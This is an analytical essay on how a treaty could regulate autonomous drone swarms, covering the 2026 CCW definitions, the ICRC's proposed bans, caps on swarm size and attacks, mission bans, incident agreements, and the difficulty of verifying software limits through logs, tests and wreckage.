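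The seven states that pressed for a treaty (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to settle the remaining disputes in treaty negotiations instead of discussing them all again first. Many other states agreed. In August, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. During the conference, Jurist reported, it counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The second count is broader, so the two figures don't show how many states changed their minds. The coalition called the outcome "watered-down". Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on earlier weapons treaties, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a weapons treaty within 15 months.

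### A route around the veto

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block it. On 29 October, its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The resolution isn't binding, but the Assembly can convene a treaty conference, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. States can also negotiate outside the UN, as they did for the 1997 landmine treaty. Reuters reported that some observers and former military officials want states to consider a new process of this kind.

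One objection to a treaty limiting swarms is that the states most likely to field them would not join. Supporters of the landmine treaty reply that it made mines less acceptable even to some armies whose governments never joined. That effect has limits, since Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia. Armies that expect swarms to save soldiers' lives may be just as reluctant to give them up.

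### Whether the draft treats a swarm as one system

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, is the last full draft before the final year of talks. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons" and other technology that can find, choose and attack targets without an operator intervening in those tasks.

A swarm can therefore count as one system. This solves a problem with the US directive, which might not cover an unarmed scout even if it chose the targets. Under the draft, the scout, the radio network and the bombers would be parts of one combination, even if no single drone carries out all three tasks. The draft also covers a swarm whose operator only sets target parameters, such as "attack only radar vehicles inside area A". A salvo of drones on preset routes would probably not count as one system, because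 nothing links the drones in flight.

But "one or more" can also be read the opposite way, because a drone that can find and attack targets alone also meets the definition. A limit of ten attacks per system would then allow a swarm of 100 drones 10 attacks if the swarm counts as one system, or 1,000 if each drone does. The draft does not cover cases where jamming splits a swarm in two, or where two swarms start to exchange targets. The simplest remedy would be to apply the limits to everything that one commander launches in one operation. The draft's phrase "the scale of the operation" gives some support for this approach.

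The expert group adopted a revised text on 4 September 2026, and the November conference endorsed it. According to 日本時事新聞, the new definition excludes weapons when the people planning or carrying out an attack decide both the specific target and the timing. This could matter for the Ukrainian trench attacks, in which the drones determine when to release their bombs. Even if an operator had picked the trench, such a swarm might count as autonomous under the UN text and semi-autonomous under the US directive, depending on whether "timing" means the moment of release or the start of the attack.

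States argued over this wording until the last week. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation thought that adding "specific" before "group of targets" might make the text more precise, but wanted the definition to stay broad. Others worried about excluding fire-and-forget weapons, which guide themselves after launch. A loose reading of "group" would create a large loophole for swarms, since an operator could select "the vehicles in this valley" and leave everything else to the drones.

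### What the draft's limits would require

The December draft lists several measures by which states "should" keep human judgement and control over these weapons. The right-hand columns show how these measures would apply to a swarm.

| Measure in the December draft | What a swarm would need | What the draft leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the types of target | A list of permitted targets and a tested recogniser | The acceptable error rate |
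| Limit the duration | A deadline, or permissions that expire | The maximum time |
| Keep to a defined perimeter | A boundary filter on each drone | The maximum area, and what to do about spoofing |
| Limit the number of engagements | A cap that holds when radio links fail | Whether the cap applies to each drone or the whole swarm |
| Prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters | Frozen target lists and boundaries | Whether learning to fly differently counts |
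| Allow timely deactivation or build in self-deactivation | A weapon lock that closes without a signal | How quickly it must work |

The imaginary swarm of 9 to 12 quadcopters in the discussion of weapons review would meet all of these. A far more dangerous swarm might meet them too, because the draft contains no numbers. A state could set a perimeter around a whole province and a limit of 5,000 attacks and still say it had limited both the area and the number of attacks.

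A stricter rule in the draft prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. The word "effects" matters for learned control, because separate hardware can limit a swarm's effects even when nobody can predict its flight paths. A swarm with predictable flight paths but an unreliable recogniser would have more trouble with this rule.

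The ban on changing mission parameters mentions "real-time machine learning". It would probably still allow drones to learn in flight how to cope with wind, since that changes neither the targets nor the area, but it would prohibit them from learning to accept new kinds of target.

Several provisions changed during 2026. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair, Robert in den Bosch, explains that he left a paragraph out of the 3 September draft because some states would not accept the word "shall", while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria regretted the loss of this paragraph, which it said dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. This is a serious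 loss for limiting swarms, because outsiders are more likely to find a factory or a stockpile than to learn how software behaved in battle.

In den Bosch also replaced terms such as "substantially" with "material", which he considered clearer. But it is not much easier to judge whether a retrained network is "materially" different than whether it is "substantially" different, the test in the US directive.

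日本時事新聞 lists limits on scale, type of target, duration and area in the adopted text. Its list omits the number of engagements, so that limit may have been dropped. The adopted text asks for deactivation only as far as feasible, and a manufacturer could cite that wording to defend a swarm that ignores recall under jamming. In a statement on the report, transcribed by the United Nations, Türkiye said that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control.

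The meaning of control is unsettled, which affects swarms in particular. The Bundestag research paper *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026) treats swarms and broken data links as special cases of human control.

### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricts the rest. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but criticised two omissions. It proposed a ban on weapons designed or used to be triggered "by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and a rule restricting all other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

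The paper gives three reasons for banning weapons that target people. First, the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Second, police forces might adopt them, although human rights law permits lethal force only as a last resort. Third, armed groups or criminals could acquire them. After the November conference, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) argued that the ban is urgently needed.

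The argument for the second rule is that an object's status can change quickly. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon, whereas a tank remains a military objective. For a swarm, the rule would remove the hardest recognition problem, which is identifying civilian vehicles in military use.

The United States and Russia reply that existing law already forbids unlawful attacks, regardless of how a weapon chooses its targets. A truck full of ammunition is a lawful target, and soldiers might object that the rule would protect it. But a swarm could still strike the truck if a person chose the target and the timing, because the swarm would not then be acting as an autonomous weapon under the September definition.

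The ban on targeting people would take away more military capability. The best-documented combat swarms attack soldiers in trenches. The ban would not affect them if their operators confirm each target and decide when to attack, but it would if the command to engage comes before the drones have found anyone. Ukraine would have to give up the option of giving the command that early, while Russia, which opposes new rules, would keep it. The ban also protects fewer people than it seems to, since a swarm could still attack a tank with its crew inside. Even so, this is the most useful of the proposals for swarms, because it prohibits the attacks for which no reliable software check exists and would not restrict a swarm that only hunts radar vehicles.

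A ban on unpredictable weapons would be harder to apply. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC said this ban had broad support but was not included in the final elements. States would have to decide how much testing makes a swarm predictable. One state might accept 300 group flights, while another might demand an explanation of why the neural networks act as they do, which no developer of a large learned controller can currently give.

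### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drones and unconventional weapons, argued in a 2020 study for the US Air Force that armed, fully autonomous drone swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction. Kallenborn reasoned that a large swarm could kill on a similar scale to some chemical weapons and could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Kallenborn also proposed banning only the riskiest autonomous weapons, including such swarms.

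Extending the term "weapons of mass destruction" to large swarms has a legal basis. In 1948, a UN commission defined such weapons as nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon with a comparable destructive effect. A thousand drones that each kill one person could kill a thousand people, and a larger swarm could kill more. The OFFSET exercises suggest that no supervisor could properly check so many targets. A ban on large swarms alone is also easier to negotiate than a general ban, because armies could keep their small swarms.

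Large numbers alone do not make a weapon indiscriminate. If 1% of a swarm's attacks hit the wrong object, 1,000 attacks produce 10 errors on average and 10 attacks produce 0.1. A larger swarm therefore does more total harm at the same error rate. A thousand drones that attack warships far from civilian shipping could be more discriminating than three drones in a town. Artillery can also kill thousands of people, but states do not call it a weapon of mass destruction.

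Kallenborn's second point is therefore more important than the first, and it depends on where a swarm operates and what it may attack. Labeling swarms weapons of mass destruction could also backfire, because some governments reserve the right to respond to such weapons with extreme force. A faulty or misidentified swarm could then start a much larger war. A ban on large swarms that search for people would address the danger more directly and would not need the label.

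### Limits on size and number of attacks

A treaty could cap the size of a swarm, for example at 100 drones. This would improve safety because testers can cover a limited range of group sizes but not every possible one. It would also reduce how many drones one software fault or one hacker could affect.

An army could evade a treaty limit on swarm size because a swarm's size depends on which drones exchange messages. It could launch ten swarms of 100 drones, each within the limit at take-off, then use a software setting to make them coordinate in the air as one group of 1,000. To prevent this, the treaty would have to limit the total number of autonomous drones in one operation, and armies that value swarms for their numbers would resist that most.

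A cap on the number of attacks per swarm addresses harm more directly than a cap on swarm size, and permissions issued before launch can enforce it without a radio link. An army could get around either cap by launching more swarms. The treaty would also have to define what counts as an attack.

A cap on the number of weapons a swarm carries is cruder but easier to check. Twelve drones carrying four bombs in total can drop at most four, whatever their software does. The cap suits drones that release bombs better than drones that are themselves weapons, because each drone of the second kind counts as at least one possible attack.

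### Bans on certain missions

States could forbid particular uses of swarms instead of limiting the swarms themselves. For example, they could ban using swarms to search for another country's nuclear missile launchers or submarines. A government that feared losing its nuclear weapons to a swarm might use them early, so even states that reject other limits have reason to consider this one. In a modest, related precedent, the presidents of the United States and China affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Bot Mutiny, the United States said that the two countries' leaders had also discussed human control over autonomous weapons during the week of the Geneva conference.

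Policing is another candidate for a mission ban, for the reasons the ICRC gives. Outsiders have a reasonable chance of noticing armed drones over a city, whereas nobody can easily tell whether a swarm at sea is looking for patrol boats or submarines. A swarm that can find radar vehicles may need little more than new training images to find missile launchers. A ban would therefore work best on missions that need special equipment or take place in public.

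### Incident agreements and codes of conduct

Rivals that will not accept limits on weapons may still want to avoid accidents. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required their warships to keep clear of each other and banned simulated attacks. In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in a report on AI and international stability. Such an agreement could cover how drones behave near another country's forces, how they signal that they are autonomous, and which areas they avoid.

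Some rules against provocative manoeuvres are harder for a swarm to follow. A ship's captain can recognise such a manoeuvre and call off the approach, whereas fifty drones that spread out to avoid each other may look as if they are surrounding a ship. A useful rule would set a minimum distance between the whole swarm and the other side's ships, which a boundary filter can enforce and the other side can check by radar. This is one of the few limits on swarms that both sides could observe directly. It would do little during a war, when enemies approach each other to attack.

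Codes of conduct are less demanding, though they cover more. A 2023 US political declaration, endorsed by more than 50 states, says that armed forces should test military AI thoroughly and be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Such a code can spread good practice among armies that already want it. For example, it could ask states to approve each swarm only for tested group sizes, which neither the US directive nor the December draft requires. But other states have no legal remedy if an army ignores the code.

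### Why software limits are hard to check

The December draft has no international inspections. It asks states to investigate possible violations themselves and encourages them to share their legal-review practices. Many law-of-war treaties lack inspections, including the protocol on blinding lasers. But armies had little need for blinding lasers. If a swarm without limits would win battles, a state has a much stronger motive to cheat, and its rivals have more reason to suspect that it is cheating.

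Inspectors do best with things that are slow to change. The next table compares possible limits on a swarm.

| Limit | What inspectors could examine | How a state could evade it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Number of drones | Stores and factories | Hide drones or convert civilian ones |
| Explosive carried | The warhead and the drone's lifting capacity | Fit a larger warhead, up to that capacity |
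| Range | The battery or fuel tank | Replace it |
| Number of drones that coordinate | Software and radio settings | Load new software |
| Types of target | The target list and the recogniser | Load new software |
| Human approval for each attack | The control station and the weapon lock | Load new software, unless the lock is separate hardware |

Suppose a state has 1,000 drones and has secretly removed the attack cap from 50 of them. If inspectors pick 60 drones at random and can read their software, they have about a 96% chance of finding at least one altered drone. But they can check only the software installed on the day of the inspection. The state could restore the approved software before the inspectors arrive and remove the cap again after they leave.

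**Sealed logs** are one suggested answer. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a version in 2013 for a treaty that would require human control of every attack. The general method has three steps:

1. The control station records each attack, including what the operator saw, what the operator approved and when.
2. The state calculates a hash of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record, and sends only the code to an international body.
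3. If another state later alleges a violation, the body asks for the record, calculates its hash and compares the two codes.

A state that sends the body a hash of its attack record can keep the record secret unless someone makes an accusation, and cannot later change it without being detected. But the hash does not show that the record was true. A state could invent an approval after the attack and then send the hash. Sending the hash before each attack would prevent this, but it requires a working link and could reveal how many attacks are coming. An operator could also approve a hundred targets in advance without looking at them, and the log would still appear valid.

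Decentralised swarms make the logs less complete. If the drones choose targets without contacting the station, the only record of those choices is on the drones, and a drone that explodes on its target destroys its own log. A missing record could then mean a violation, jamming or a successful attack. Logs are therefore much better for checking compliance with a rule that a person must approve each target than with a rule about how drones choose targets on their own.

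**Test records** would give inspectors more information about a swarm's quality, including which group sizes the state has flown, how often the recogniser failed, and whether anyone tested the swarm under jamming. States will be reluctant to show these records, because an enemy could use them to learn how to defeat the swarm. Inspectors could instead ask to watch a test with drones and targets they choose. Even then, software can behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them, and regulators took years to find out.

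Special chips could report which software a drone is running and sign the report with a key that the drone's owner cannot read. Rivals would have to trust these reports even though the owner can open the drone and alter or replace the chip. Such trust may be realistic between allies that share a swarm, but much less so between Russia and the United States.

Wreckage is evidence that the owner cannot edit after an attack. The lack of antennas in the wreckage from Zaporizhzhia, for example, suggests that no operator approved the drone's final target by radio. Wreckage cannot show whether an operator considered an approval carefully, and a state can dispute where the parts came from. But a treaty could require every armed drone to carry a receiver and a separate weapon lock that opens only with a fresh permission. Investigators could then look for both in a drone's remains, and a missing receiver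 or lock would be a violation regardless of the drone's software.
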